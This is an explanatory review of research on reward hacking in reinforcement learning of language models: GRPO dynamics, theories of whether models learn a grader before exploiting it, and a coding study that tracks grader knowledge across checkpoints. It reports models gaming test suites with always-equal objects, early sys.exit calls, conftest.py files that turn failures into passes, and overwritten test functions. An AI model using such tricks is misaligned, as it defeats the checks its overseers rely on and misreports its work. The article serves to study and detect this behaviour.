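# Whether AI systems learn how a grader works before they exploit it, and whether that learning can be detected

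## Graders, exploitation and what it means to learn a grader

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. For large language models, another program, called the grader, usually does the scoring, because a training run needs far more scores than people could supply. The grader can be a suite of tests that runs the model's code, a reward model (a neural network that predicts human ratings), or a second language model that marks answers against a written rubric.

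Graders have gaps, and a model can sometimes use one to score well without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, or exploitation. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect stand-in for the goal leads to poor performance on the goal itself. Engineers had seen the behaviour well before then. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected cases from evolutionary computing, where programs improve by random variation and selection. In one case, the search was meant to repair a faulty sorting program but made it always return an empty list, which the tests scored as being in order.

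Nothing in that evolutionary search represented the tests. A language model could represent them, because its training text includes a great deal about software testing and it can write down guesses about how its work will be scored. If the model learns how the grader works before exploiting it, there is something to detect in advance, but there may not be if it finds exploits by trial and error, as the search did.

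### How training against a grader works

Suppose a model has to write a function that takes a list of numbers and returns them in ascending order. The grader runs the function on five lists and checks that no number in each output is smaller than the one before it. It does not check that the output contains the same numbers as the input. A function that sorts correctly passes all five tests, but so does one that ignores its input and returns an empty list.

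In one training step, the model answers the prompt several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ. Each answer is a rollout. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving the code. The grader scores every rollout, and the algorithm uses the scores to update the model's weights. Engineers periodically save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, which lets researchers later examine the model as it was at that step.

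Most experiments on exploitation use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which compares rollouts for the same prompt with one another. If a group of $G$ rollouts has scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A rollout's text becomes more likely in future if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If fifteen of sixteen attempts at the sorting task crash and score 0, while one returns an empty list and scores 1, the exploit's advantage is about 3.9 and each failure's is about −0.26. The update therefore strongly reinforces a single lucky exploit. If instead all sixteen pass, some by sorting and some by returning the empty list, every advantage is zero and nothing discourages the exploit. *RePO* (2025) points out that a group with identical scores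 gives the algorithm little to learn from.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, shows the scale of real training runs. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained it for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions per step, or 512 in total per step. They used only rule-based graders for reasoning tasks, such as test suites for code, because they had seen models exploit neural reward models in large-scale training. Test suites are harder to exploit, but the sorting example shows that a simple trick can be enough.

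### What counts as an exploit, and when exploitation starts

The proxy reward is the score used to train the model. The intended reward, which many papers call the gold reward or true reward, measures more fully whether the model did the task. Researchers compute it but don't use it in training. For the sorting task, it could come from a stricter test that compares each output with the correctly sorted list.

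In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models solve arithmetic puzzles and can edit both the file that holds the puzzle and the file that tests the answer. The paper defines an exploit as a rollout with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

Partial credit makes the boundary of exploitation less clear. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) scores code by the fraction of tests it passes, and counts a hack when the proxy reward is at least 0.8 and the gold reward is below 0.1. Some programs fall between a hack and a correct solution because they pass the weak tests but only some of the strong ones. A sorting function that breaks on negative numbers would be one, and it looks more like ordinary bad code than exploitation.

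Definitions based on the two rewards also leave out failed attempts. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) studies a setting where the model can overwrite the function that runs the tests. It has separate categories for a model that tries this and fails, and for one that overwrites the tests although its solution is correct. Neither is an exploit under the reward-based definition. The exploit rate, which is the share of sampled rollouts that are exploits, can therefore be zero even when the model often attempts to tamper with the tests.

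Onset is the training step at which the exploit rate passes some threshold. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) define it as $t_\tau = \min\{t : H_t \geq \tau\}$, where $H_t$ is the exploit rate at step $t$, and set $\tau$ at 0.5. Beigi and colleagues require a rate of 0.25 at two evaluations in a row. The choice affects any claim about early warning, because a signal's lead time is the number of steps between the signal and onset. If a run reaches 0.25 at step 140 and 0.5 at step 170, a signal at step 100 has a lead time of 40 steps under the lower threshold and 70 under the higher.

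Onset is even harder to date when the judge is a language model. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. They date onset to the earliest step at which the gap between the biased and clean scores has reached a set size and the shortcut has become common among high-scoring answers. They repeat the calculation with twelve pairs of thresholds, take the most frequent result as the onset and report the whole range. For self-praise on an instruction-following task, the range is only steps 478 to 492. For a bias towards a particular output format, it is steps 301 to 443, a spread of 142 steps, so a claimed lead of 40 steps would mean very little. Deng and colleagues found that onset also varies by chance between repeated runs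 of the same training recipe.

### Four things that learning a grader can mean

In the weakest sense of learning a grader, a model *fits* it, meaning that the model's outputs come to match what the grader rewards. All successful training does this. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model can reliably take high-reward actions without reasoning about the reward process or representing reward at all. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the example of a model that always adds a "skip" marker to difficult tests out of a narrow habit. A model that returns empty lists because they have scored well would be a similar case.

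*Predicting* the grader is more demanding. Shown a candidate solution, the model can tell whether the grader will accept it. On ordinary solutions, acceptance and correctness nearly always go together, so a model that merely recognises good code will predict the grader well. Correct predictions are better evidence that the model has learned the grader in cases where acceptance and correctness differ, such as the empty list.

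*Knowing the gap* means representing what the grader fails to check. For the sorting task, the model would have to represent that the tests check order but not contents, and that a function can therefore pass without sorting. This requires knowing about the task as well as the grader. Beigi and colleagues therefore measure three components: whether the model correctly judges if a solution does the task, whether it predicts the grader's verdict, and whether it can name the mechanism that lets a wrong solution pass.

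One of their traces involves sorting, with a different exploit from the empty list. The model returns a special object that compares equal to anything, so any comparison with the right answer succeeds. At step 40, the model describes this trick in its chain of thought and treats the result as a correct solution. By step 140, it submits the same trick while writing that it does not solve the problem and that the tests will accept it anyway. The proxy reward is identical at both steps. In this trace, at least, the model used the exploit before it acknowledged that the exploit does not solve the problem, although it could already describe the mechanism at step 40.

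In the strongest sense, a model has learned a grader when it *acts on* what it represents about the grader. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking along these lines, as the degree to which behaviour is causally sensitive to beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model could explain the empty-list trick when asked and still sort the numbers every time, without using what it knows. Reward-seeking need not involve exploitation, since a model that believes its grader rewards honest work may do honest work for that reason.

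### How researchers look for grader knowledge

The most direct evidence of what a model has learned about its grader is its chain of thought. Beigi and colleagues give two language models the task, the reasoning and the submitted solution, withhold both rewards, and have them rate from 0 to 5 how clearly the reasoning expresses each component. A statement that the tests only check order needs little interpretation, but reasoning that doesn't mention the grader is harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down, and that written reasoning about graders often doesn't correspond clearly to the final action.

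Researchers can also question the model directly. They show a saved checkpoint a task and a fixed solution, then ask questions such as whether a limited grader would accept the solution and what the grader might miss. Because the solutions are fixed, changes in the answers across checkpoints reflect changes in the model. Beigi and colleagues used this method to recover knowledge that the chain of thought left out. But the questions tell the model that the grader is limited and direct its attention to the exploit. A good answer therefore shows that the model can work out what the grader misses when prompted, but not whether it does so while solving a task.

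A linear probe skips the model's words and reads its activations, the long lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes text. The probe is a simple classifier that learns which direction in those numbers separates examples with some property from examples without it. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, use a close relative. They wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in one concept, such as taking a shortcut or awareness of an automated evaluator, and averaged the difference in activations over 60 pairs:

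$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i^+ - h_i^-)$$

Here $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the activations for the two sentences of a pair. Projecting a rollout's activations onto $d$ gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. The scores ranked the two sentences correctly in all 20 further pairs. The sentences had nothing to do with code, which lowers the risk that the direction merely picks up programming vocabulary. Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information can be read from the activations. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention, such as removing the direction and checking whether the exploit rate falls.

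Changing beliefs is the method aimed squarely at use. In synthetic document finetuning, researchers train a model further on invented articles and textbook pages written as if some claim were true. Højmark and colleagues do this to two copies of one model. One copy learns that the grader rewards a feature $f$ of the code (a certain way of writing loops, say) while a second authority $D$, such as the user, prefers its opposite; the other copy learns the reverse. The measure is

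$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

which is the difference in how often the two copies produce the feature. The opposing authority is there for a reason. With a belief about the grader alone, the model might infer that users want the same thing, or might produce the feature simply because the documents kept mentioning it. Stating the preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may disbelieve it or take it for a test. The method's limit is that the researchers supply the belief. A large gap shows what the model does with a belief about its grader, and leaves open whether ordinary training ever gave it an accurate one.

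### Before what?

"Before exploitation" can refer to three different moments. The strictest is before the first exploit, which is hard to observe because exploits may be rare. At 512 rollouts per step, a behaviour with a probability of one in ten thousand per rollout appears about once every twenty steps. Researchers who log only some rollouts, or evaluate only at checkpoints, can easily miss the first few occurrences.

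Most measurements are taken later, when exploits have begun but are not yet common. Even an exploit rate of 5 per cent means about 26 exploits in every step of that size, and the algorithm can reinforce the behaviour each time. Knowledge of the grader that appears at this stage could as easily result from exploitation as cause it. In the sorting trace, the model was already submitting its trick at step 40, but Beigi and colleagues date the start of sustained exploitation to about step 164.

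Wu and Tang's experiment shows especially clearly that models can start attempting an exploit well before successful exploits become common. They gave two small models permission to rewrite the function that tests their code. Many rollouts tried this from the first step, but most failed because the rewritten tests contained checks that the model's own solution could not pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly went back to attempting the problems. They then returned to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that always pass, and successful exploits became dominant. A signal at step 20 would come well after the first attempts but before successful exploits were common.

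In the loosest sense, "before" means before the problem is visible in the score curve. In ordinary training, engineers see the proxy reward, and exploitation raises it, so exploitation looks like progress. Wang and colleagues observe that with language-model judges the failure often becomes visible only after training has derailed. A detector that catches the problem earlier than the score curve does can be useful in practice, even if it detects exploitation long after it has become routine. But it would not show whether the model learned how the grader works before exploiting it.

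All three moments occur during training, so the lead of one over another is measured in training steps. A warning can also come early within a single response. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) applies linear classifiers to a model's activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) to estimate, while the model is still writing, whether the response is a hack. Such a monitor could stop a bad answer before it is finished, but the models in the study had already learned to exploit from finetuning on examples of it. A chain of thought can also lead readers to confuse a warning early in a response with one early in training, because remarks about the tests naturally precede the code that cheats them. The remarks could come first in every exploit even if no checkpoint before the first exploit showed any knowledge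 of the grader.

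## Why exploitation could come with or without knowledge of the grader

A model that passes sorting tests by returning an empty list may have worked out what the tests miss, or it may have found the trick by chance. The score is the same in both cases, so any difference has to show in the order of events during training or in how the model responds when something changes.

If knowledge comes first, training gradually teaches the model what the grader checks, and the model then uses that knowledge to exploit the grader. A checkpoint saved before the first exploit should therefore be able to identify wrong solutions that would pass. Different exploits of the same gap in the grader should also appear at about the same time, since they all rely on the same knowledge.

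On a selection-first account, the model first produces exploits through random variation in its answers, and training makes them more common because they score well. The model learns how the grader works only later, if at all. Early exploits should be scattered and often botched. If engineers fixed the flaw in the grader, the model should keep trying the old exploit until low scores made it rare.

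On a prior-knowledge account, a language model learns how graders work before reinforcement learning starts. The huge body of text used in pretraining, its initial training, includes material on test suites, exam marking and reward hacking itself. The model may therefore be able to explain the empty-list trick at step 0, and reinforcement learning then changes only how often it uses what it knows. Every run would start with this knowledge, including runs that never produce an exploit, so detecting it would not help predict which runs will exploit the grader.

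Mixtures are possible, and probably common. Pretraining might make an exploit likely enough to appear now and then, and selection might do the rest.

### Knowing what earns reward and wanting it

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two possibilities for trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach a goal. Such a system can internalise the training objective, so that its own goal comes to match what training rewards. Or it can model the objective as a fact about its surroundings and use that knowledge to pursue a different goal. A coding model that has learned how its tests work could use that knowledge to cheat, or to warn the user that the tests are weak.

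*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argued that training with policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, need not produce a system that aims at reward. For example, a robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin was probably processing information about rubbish and bins when it acted, so training mostly strengthens those computations. It strengthens computations about reward only if the robot was already performing them.

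Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that seek it, because training selects equally for everything that accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Turner tentatively guessed that computations about reward would form only after other kinds had, which matches the order of events in the selection-first account.

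Some critics thought Turner's essay was too narrow. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) records an objection from the pseudonymous writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner had by then added a note limiting the essay to policy gradient methods. The experiments on exploitation mostly use GRPO, which is one of these methods, so the objection matters less here.

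Pretraining is a bigger problem for the argument, and Turner admitted in 2022 to not having analysed it. *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (Turner, 2025) concedes a lot to the prior-knowledge account by withdrawing the claim that a system early in reinforcement learning won't know about reward. Language models have already learned the concept in pretraining, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

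The follow-up also distinguishes seeking the reward number for its own sake from finding unintended ways to score well, such as hard-coding test answers, and argues that nearly all observed reward hacking is the second kind. One commenter doubted that the distinction matters except in the rare cases where a model can overwrite the stored number. It also matters little for the present question, because a model can know exactly what its tests miss without seeking the reward number for its own sake. Another commenter observed that models like OpenAI's o3 sometimes do strange new things that training never explicitly rewarded, as long as these fit the model's idea of solving the task. If so, simple selection cannot be the full explanation, because training cannot have reinforced a trick the model never tried.

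Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, argue that a pattern of computation gains influence if it leads to behaviour that training rewards, but that the model's prior tendencies also matter. They suggest that many current models finish training without some exploits that selection would have favoured, because they never happened to try them. They also give a reason for selection to favour knowledge of the grader. In an unfamiliar task, a model has no existing habit that scores well, so training reinforces whatever general reasoning about scoring succeeds.

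*Physics of RL* (2026) turns this into a toy model. It sorts rollouts by whether the AI reasons about reward before acting, and gives each kind its own success rate. The more often the AI produces one kind, the faster that kind's success rate improves. On a single task, reasoning about reward can become dominant if it starts out more successful and the direct approach doesn't improve too quickly. With more varied tasks, it can become dominant from a lower starting frequency, provided that it transfers between tasks. The toy model uses no training data, and its assumptions are admittedly unrealistic. Still, it shows that selection could increase reasoning about the grader, so such an increase wouldn't by itself support the knowledge-first account.

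### How far chance and reinforcement can go

Selection can be worked out exactly in a simple case. Suppose the model has two behaviours, an exploit with probability $p$ and average score $r_E$, and an honest attempt with probability $1-p$ and average score $r_H$. Let each behaviour's share grow in proportion to its current share and to how far its score exceeds the overall average $\bar r$. Biologists use the same rule, called the replicator equation, for competing types in a population. For the exploit,

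$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,p\,(r_E - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = p\,r_E + (1-p)\,r_H$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. Since $r_E - \bar r = (1-p)(r_E - r_H)$, this becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = k\,p(1-p), \qquad k = \eta\,(r_E - r_H)$$

If $k$ is constant, dividing both sides by $p(1-p)$ and integrating gives

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \ln\frac{p(0)}{1-p(0)} + kt$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the exploit, and it rises in a straight line.

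An exploit that starts at one rollout in ten thousand has log-odds of −9.21. If its log-odds grow by $k = 0.05$ per step, the exploit rate reaches 0.1 per cent near step 46, 5 per cent near step 125 and 50 per cent near step 184. Someone who samples 100 answers at step 46 has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing an exploit. But at 512 rollouts per step, the run has produced about nine exploits by then, and about 520 by step 125. Steady growth in log-odds can therefore look like a long quiet period followed by a sudden takeover, even if the model knows nothing about the grader.

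### How real algorithms depart from the equation

Ordinary policy gradients put rare behaviours at a greater disadvantage. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers a model with one adjustable number, called a logit, for each behaviour, where a higher logit means a higher probability. Each logit changes by the behaviour's probability times its advantage. A rare exploit therefore grows slowly, both because its logit barely changes and because a given change in the logit has little effect on a tiny probability. With two behaviours, the exploit's probability $p$ follows $dp/dt = k\,p^2(1-p)^2$, where $k$ combines the constants.

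GRPO makes up part of the difference by dividing by the spread of scores. For pass-or-fail rewards, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that the expected update is the pass rate's gradient, divided by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If only the exploit passes, so that $p$ is also the pass rate, growth becomes $dp/dt = k\,[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that GRPO still performs gradient ascent on a rescaled version of the probability of success, so the division changes how fast the model learns each prompt but not which answers count as successes.

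Solving the three equations with the same starting rate of 0.01 per cent and the same $k = 0.05$ gives these times in training steps:

| Exploit rate reached | Replicator equation | GRPO, very large groups | Ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 46 | 2,740 | 180,000 |
| 5% | 125 | 3,830 | 199,900 |
| 50% | 184 | 4,000 | 200,300 |

The absolute numbers mean little, because $k$ depends on the learning rate and a language model's behaviours share weights, but the shape of the curve is more informative. Under the replicator equation, the exploit's rise from 5 to 50 per cent takes about a third of the total time. Under GRPO it takes about 4 per cent, and under the ordinary gradient about a quarter of one per cent. GRPO and the ordinary gradient therefore keep the exploit rare for longer and then make it spread more abruptly, and neither effect requires any knowledge of the grader.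 They also bend the log-odds line upwards, so a straight line extended from early measurements would predict onset too late.

The starting rate also matters more under the ordinary gradient. An exploit that starts at 1 per cent reaches 50 per cent in 92 steps under the replicator equation, half the earlier time. Under the ordinary gradient it needs about 2,200 steps, roughly a ninetieth of the earlier time. Pretraining that makes an exploit uncommon rather than extremely rare could therefore determine whether selection makes it common within a realistic run.

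GRPO's help for rare exploits is limited in two ways. In a group of 16, no attempt can get an advantage above the 3.9 that a lone exploit gets, so for exploits much rarer than one in 16, the boost over the ordinary gradient levels off at about fourfold. The boost also mostly disappears when honest attempts often pass. If half of them do, the spread of rewards is already about 0.5, and a rare exploit gets an advantage of only about 1.

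A group also carries a signal only if some of its rollouts pass and others fail. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) gives the chance that a group of $G$ rollouts carries no signal as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance that a rollout passes. If only the exploit passes, and it appears in one rollout in ten thousand, 99.84 per cent of 16-rollout groups carry no signal. Early growth therefore comes in jumps that depend on chance, and two runs of the same recipe can take off at quite different times. Popular variants of GRPO change the odds, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). Dr. GRPO drops the division by the spread of rewards, which removes the boost that division gives, while DAPO removes the groups that carry no signal, so the whole update comes from groups with both passes and failures.

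GRPO may do little to reinforce rare successes in practice. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) took correct answers that a model had sampled on 800 training problems and compared their probabilities before and after training. GRPO tended to raise the probability of answers that were already likely, and almost never did so for the least likely ones. However, the study looked at correct solutions rather than exploits, and it ranked individual texts. An exploit can be written in many ways, so it may become more common even if the exact text in which it first appeared does not.

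Finally, an exploit competes with honest solutions that also pass. Geodesic simulates a model that can solve 80 per cent of tasks honestly and has an exploit that always works. When the exploit starts out rare, the model learns honest solving first and turns to the exploit later, when only the exploit can raise its score further. With small samples, a few early exploits can cause the model to learn the exploit first in some runs. Exploitation can therefore appear late, once a model is good at the task, and look like the result of growing sophistication even though the model has learned nothing about the grader.

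### Growth of exploits in theory and in a small language model

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this competition without assuming that the model has just two behaviours. They idealise training as gradient flow, a smooth and exact climb in the grader's reward, and assume that the grader accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let $p$ now be the share of answers that the grader accepts, $q$ the share of accepted answers that are exploits, and $z$ the log-odds of exploits against correct answers. Then

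$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)\Big[(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)^{\top}(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

The vectors $\bar s_H$, $\bar s_G$ and $\bar s_N$ are the directions of weight change that most increase the log-probability of exploits, correct answers and rejected answers, respectively.

The first term, called leakage, is positive when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct answers. For instance, learning to return a list without crashing might help the empty-list trick more than it helps real sorting. The second term is never negative and grows with the exploits' share, so exploitation can lead to more exploitation. Neither term depends on whether the model represents the grader.

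The equation also shows how an exploit can fail to spread. In the simplest case, where correct, exploiting and rejected answers have separate logits, the log-odds of exploiting versus correct answers change at a rate proportional to the exploit's probability minus that of correct answers. An exploit that scores no better than honest work and starts out rarer therefore becomes even less likely relative to correct answers. To spread, it needs leakage, luck or tasks that the model cannot solve honestly.

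Moya and colleagues tested the theory on artificial choice problems, including one where a neural network with 16 hidden units scored responses described by four numbers each. When exploits made up half of the accepted answers at the start, correctness fell throughout. When they made up 30 per cent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 10 per cent both reward and correctness improved. The network showed the standard pattern of rising reward and falling correctness even though it had no description of the grader to learn from.

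Their language-model experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, which has about half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table. The grader checked only the last pair, and every prompt included a hint that was wrong except in that pair, so the model could exploit the grader by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. Over 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with GRPO, which used 320 sampled responses, the share of answers that passed rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. The pass rate rose and correctness fell in all five repetitions.

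This confirms that GRPO can amplify an exploit very quickly, but it cannot show how exploits first arise, because the researchers had taught the exploit beforehand. It made up 39 per cent of answers at the start, which is already past the threshold for onset under some definitions. The researchers also did not measure the model's knowledge of the grader.

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone cannot, in general, reveal exploitation. Two worlds could have the same grader, with every accepted answer correct in one and some wrong in the other. Training depends only on the grader's verdicts, so with the same random choices both worlds produce the same answers, updates and weights. A monitor that uses only this record therefore cannot tell them apart. It needs some outside knowledge of the task, even if that is only an understanding of what sorting means. In the digit task,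 checking a quarter of accepted answers, about 72 per run, provided enough of this knowledge for a corrected version of training to reach 95.2 per cent correctness.

### Older cases of sudden change

Evolutionary computing provides the clearest examples of exploitation without knowledge of the grader. Besides the sorting program, Lehman and colleagues describe simulated creatures, bred for speed, that grew tall and fell over, and others that gained energy from errors in the physics simulator. In a tic-tac-toe contest on an unlimited board, one program won by playing so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed. Variation and selection found all of these exploits. Language models differ because even their random variations on a program are usually plausible code.

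Abrupt shifts have also appeared in reinforcement learning agents without language. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different capability on flawed rewards. In some settings, agents past a certain level of capability changed strategy, and the intended reward dropped sharply. In a traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, a more capable agent stopped a car on the slip road so that traffic on the main road could keep moving fast. The paper proposes anomaly detection as a safeguard, comparing an agent's choices with those of a trusted one. That can catch a change in behaviour, but it isn't designed to find knowledge that has not yet affected behaviour. The shifts were mainly between agents of different capability, so they provide little evidence about when shifts happen within one run.

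The best precedent for the knowledge-first account comes from work on grokking, a sudden jump in performance on new examples long after a network has memorised its training examples. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues studied grokking in small networks that learned addition on a clock-like number system. They worked out the algorithm that a fully trained network used, then measured the algorithm's components at earlier checkpoints. They found that the algorithm had been forming gradually well before performance jumped.

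Knowledge of a grader might build up unseen in the same way. But Nanda and colleagues knew what to look for only because they had already reverse-engineered the finished network. Hidden progress alone also isn't evidence for knowledge over selection, since the log-odds of the exploit in the two-behaviour equation rise steadily too while the curve looks flat.

### Four tests for an early signal

A signal from a model's reasoning, answers or activations can be judged by four questions.

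1. Does it come before the first exploit? At an exploit rate of one in ten thousand, 1,000 answers from a checkpoint will miss the exploit nine times in ten, a difficulty for checkpoint studies such as Beigi and colleagues' coding experiment. The signal should also be weaker at step 0, because knowledge from pretraining would precede the first exploit too.

2. Does it predict anything beyond the current exploit rate? Under the replicator equation with $k = 0.05$, a rate of 5 per cent already implies 50 per cent some 59 steps later. A signal that merely tracks the exploit rate would therefore appear to give 59 steps of warning. The fair comparison is between runs with the same exploit rate and different signals, which also matters for forecasts like those of Deng and colleagues.

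3. Does it follow a changed grader? Researchers can close one gap, open another and give the model some way to find out, such as a description of the new tests. Knowledge of the grader should shift to the new gap before further training on scores. A reinforced habit should stay with the old trick.

4. Does removing it reduce exploitation? Honest performance has to hold up at the same time, since a model that has become worse at writing code will also write fewer working exploits. Passing this test would show that the model uses the knowledge, but not whether it came from pretraining or from the run itself.

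## A coding experiment that measured grader knowledge throughout training

To find out whether models learn how a grader works before they exploit it, researchers have to measure that knowledge repeatedly during training and compare its growth with the exploit rate. Beigi and colleagues did this with coding models in June 2026. They conclude that the models acquire a capability the researchers call PRIME (Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation) about 40 steps before exploitation becomes established. Their results are good evidence that something relevant grows before exploits become common, but much weaker evidence that it comes before the first exploit, and one of their own examples counts against this second claim.

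### The tasks, the grader and the training run

The experiment used about 3,200 competitive programming problems from the CodeContests collection for training, and about 1,350 others for tuning the measurements, questioning the checkpoints and testing the final models. The model saw only the problem statement, and nobody told it what the tests were or that they had weaknesses.

The grader ran each program with pytest, a widely used tool for testing Python code. Its tests were incomplete, and three tricks also let a program pass without solving the problem. The program could return an object that compares equal to anything, as in the sorting trace. It could call `sys.exit` to end the test process with a success code before any check failed. Or it could include a file named `conftest.py`, which pytest loads automatically and which can turn failures into passes in the test report.

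The proxy reward was the fraction of tests passed, and the intended reward came from a fuller set of tests. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model with 14 billion parameters. The training algorithm was GRPO.

The pass rate on the training grader climbed to 0.86, while the pass rate on the fuller tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Between that peak and the last 60 steps, programs that passed the training tests but only part of the fuller set became more common for a while. Most of the rise in exploitation came in the last 60 steps, and the exploit rate levelled off near 0.65.

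### How the study measured grader knowledge

The study divides grader knowledge into three components: judging correctness, predicting acceptance and identifying an exploit. It measures them using the model's chain of thought, its answers to direct questions and its activations.

For the direct questions, the researchers assembled a fixed set of problems with finished solutions. Some solutions were sound, some partly sound, some plainly broken and some exploits. They then asked every checkpoint three separate questions about each solution:

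- Does it correctly solve the task?
- Would a limited evaluator, such as an incomplete test harness, accept it, and what might that evaluator check or miss?
- Is there a concrete mechanism by which it could pass despite failing the task?

Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers from 0 to 5. When an audit grouped the scores as high or low, the two models agreed in 94 per cent of cases, and human annotators agreed with them in 92 per cent.

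This agreement shows that the judges applied the scoring rules consistently. But under those rules, judges give higher scores to clear, specific answers, whether or not they are right, and cannot use test results. A confident, detailed explanation of why an object that compares equal to everything solves a sorting problem could therefore get top marks for judging correctness.

For the activation measure, the researchers recorded the model's activations at the last token of each question, before it began to answer. Like Wu and Tang, they defined each component's direction as a difference in average activations, here between questions whose answers scored 4 or more and questions whose answers scored 1 or less. They computed the directions once, at step 200, and then measured how strongly the activations at other checkpoints pointed in those directions.

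On examples not used for fitting, the activation directions separated high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, both the inputs and the labels came from the direct questions, so if those questions measure the wrong thing, the directions probably will too.

### Which signals came first

The researchers date each component to the step when its score passed 0.25. Sustained exploitation, at a rate of 25 per cent, began at about step 164.

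| Component | Onset in activations | Onset by direct questions | Steps from question onset to sustained exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 22 | 27 | 137 |
| Predicting acceptance | 43 | 47 | 117 |
| Identifying an exploit | 96 | 103 | 61 |

The order fits the knowledge-first account, in which the model learns what a good solution is, then what the grader accepts, and then how to exploit the difference. But a knowledge score of 0.25 is not comparable to an exploit rate of 25 per cent. If exploitation were counted as starting at a rate of 5 or 1 per cent instead, every lead in the table would be shorter.

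The early onset for judging correctness is also misleading. By step 27 the model had started to give clear verdicts, but its verdicts on exploits were mostly wrong. At step 40 it still treated 82 per cent of the exploits in the fixed set as correct solutions in its reasoning. It acknowledged that the output was wrong in only 11 per cent of cases, rising to 34 per cent at step 80, 52 per cent at step 140 and 74 per cent at step 200. It therefore recognised most exploits as failures only from around step 140, which is about 24 steps before sustained exploitation, not 137.

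In the sorting trace, the model solved the problem honestly at step 20 with Python's built-in sorting function. By step 40, it was using the always-equal object instead, which it believed was a correct solution. At step 80, it was still unsure whether the trick counted.

The exploit at step 40 therefore came before the onset for predicting acceptance and more than 50 steps before the onset for identifying an exploit. Only the correctness component had passed its threshold by then, and the model misjudged correctness in this case.

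This also may not have been the run's first exploit. The honest program had passed the training tests, so the trick earned nothing extra on this problem. The model may have found the trick by chance here, or it may have carried it over from harder problems where the trick had already been rewarded.

At step 40, however, the model already had some knowledge of the grader. It wrote that the object would ensure "equality with the target", although it had never seen the tests. It evidently assumed that something would compare its output with an expected answer, an assumption a coding model could easily have learned in pretraining. It lacked the idea that code could pass this comparison without solving the problem.

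One trace is not enough to tell how common such early exploits were, and the paper does not report when the first one occurred. A result from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, suggests that they may be easy to miss. EleutherAI's method searches for exploits by starting the model off with reasoning that tends to lead to them. Early in training, this method underestimated exploit rates by orders of magnitude, as one would expect if many early exploits come without such reasoning.

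### What the direct questions measure

Throughout training, the model showed more apparent knowledge of the grader when asked directly than in its chain of thought. Of the exploit mechanisms it could identify when asked, 32.7 per cent were missing from its written reasoning. Beigi and colleagues take this as a reason to rely on the direct questions.

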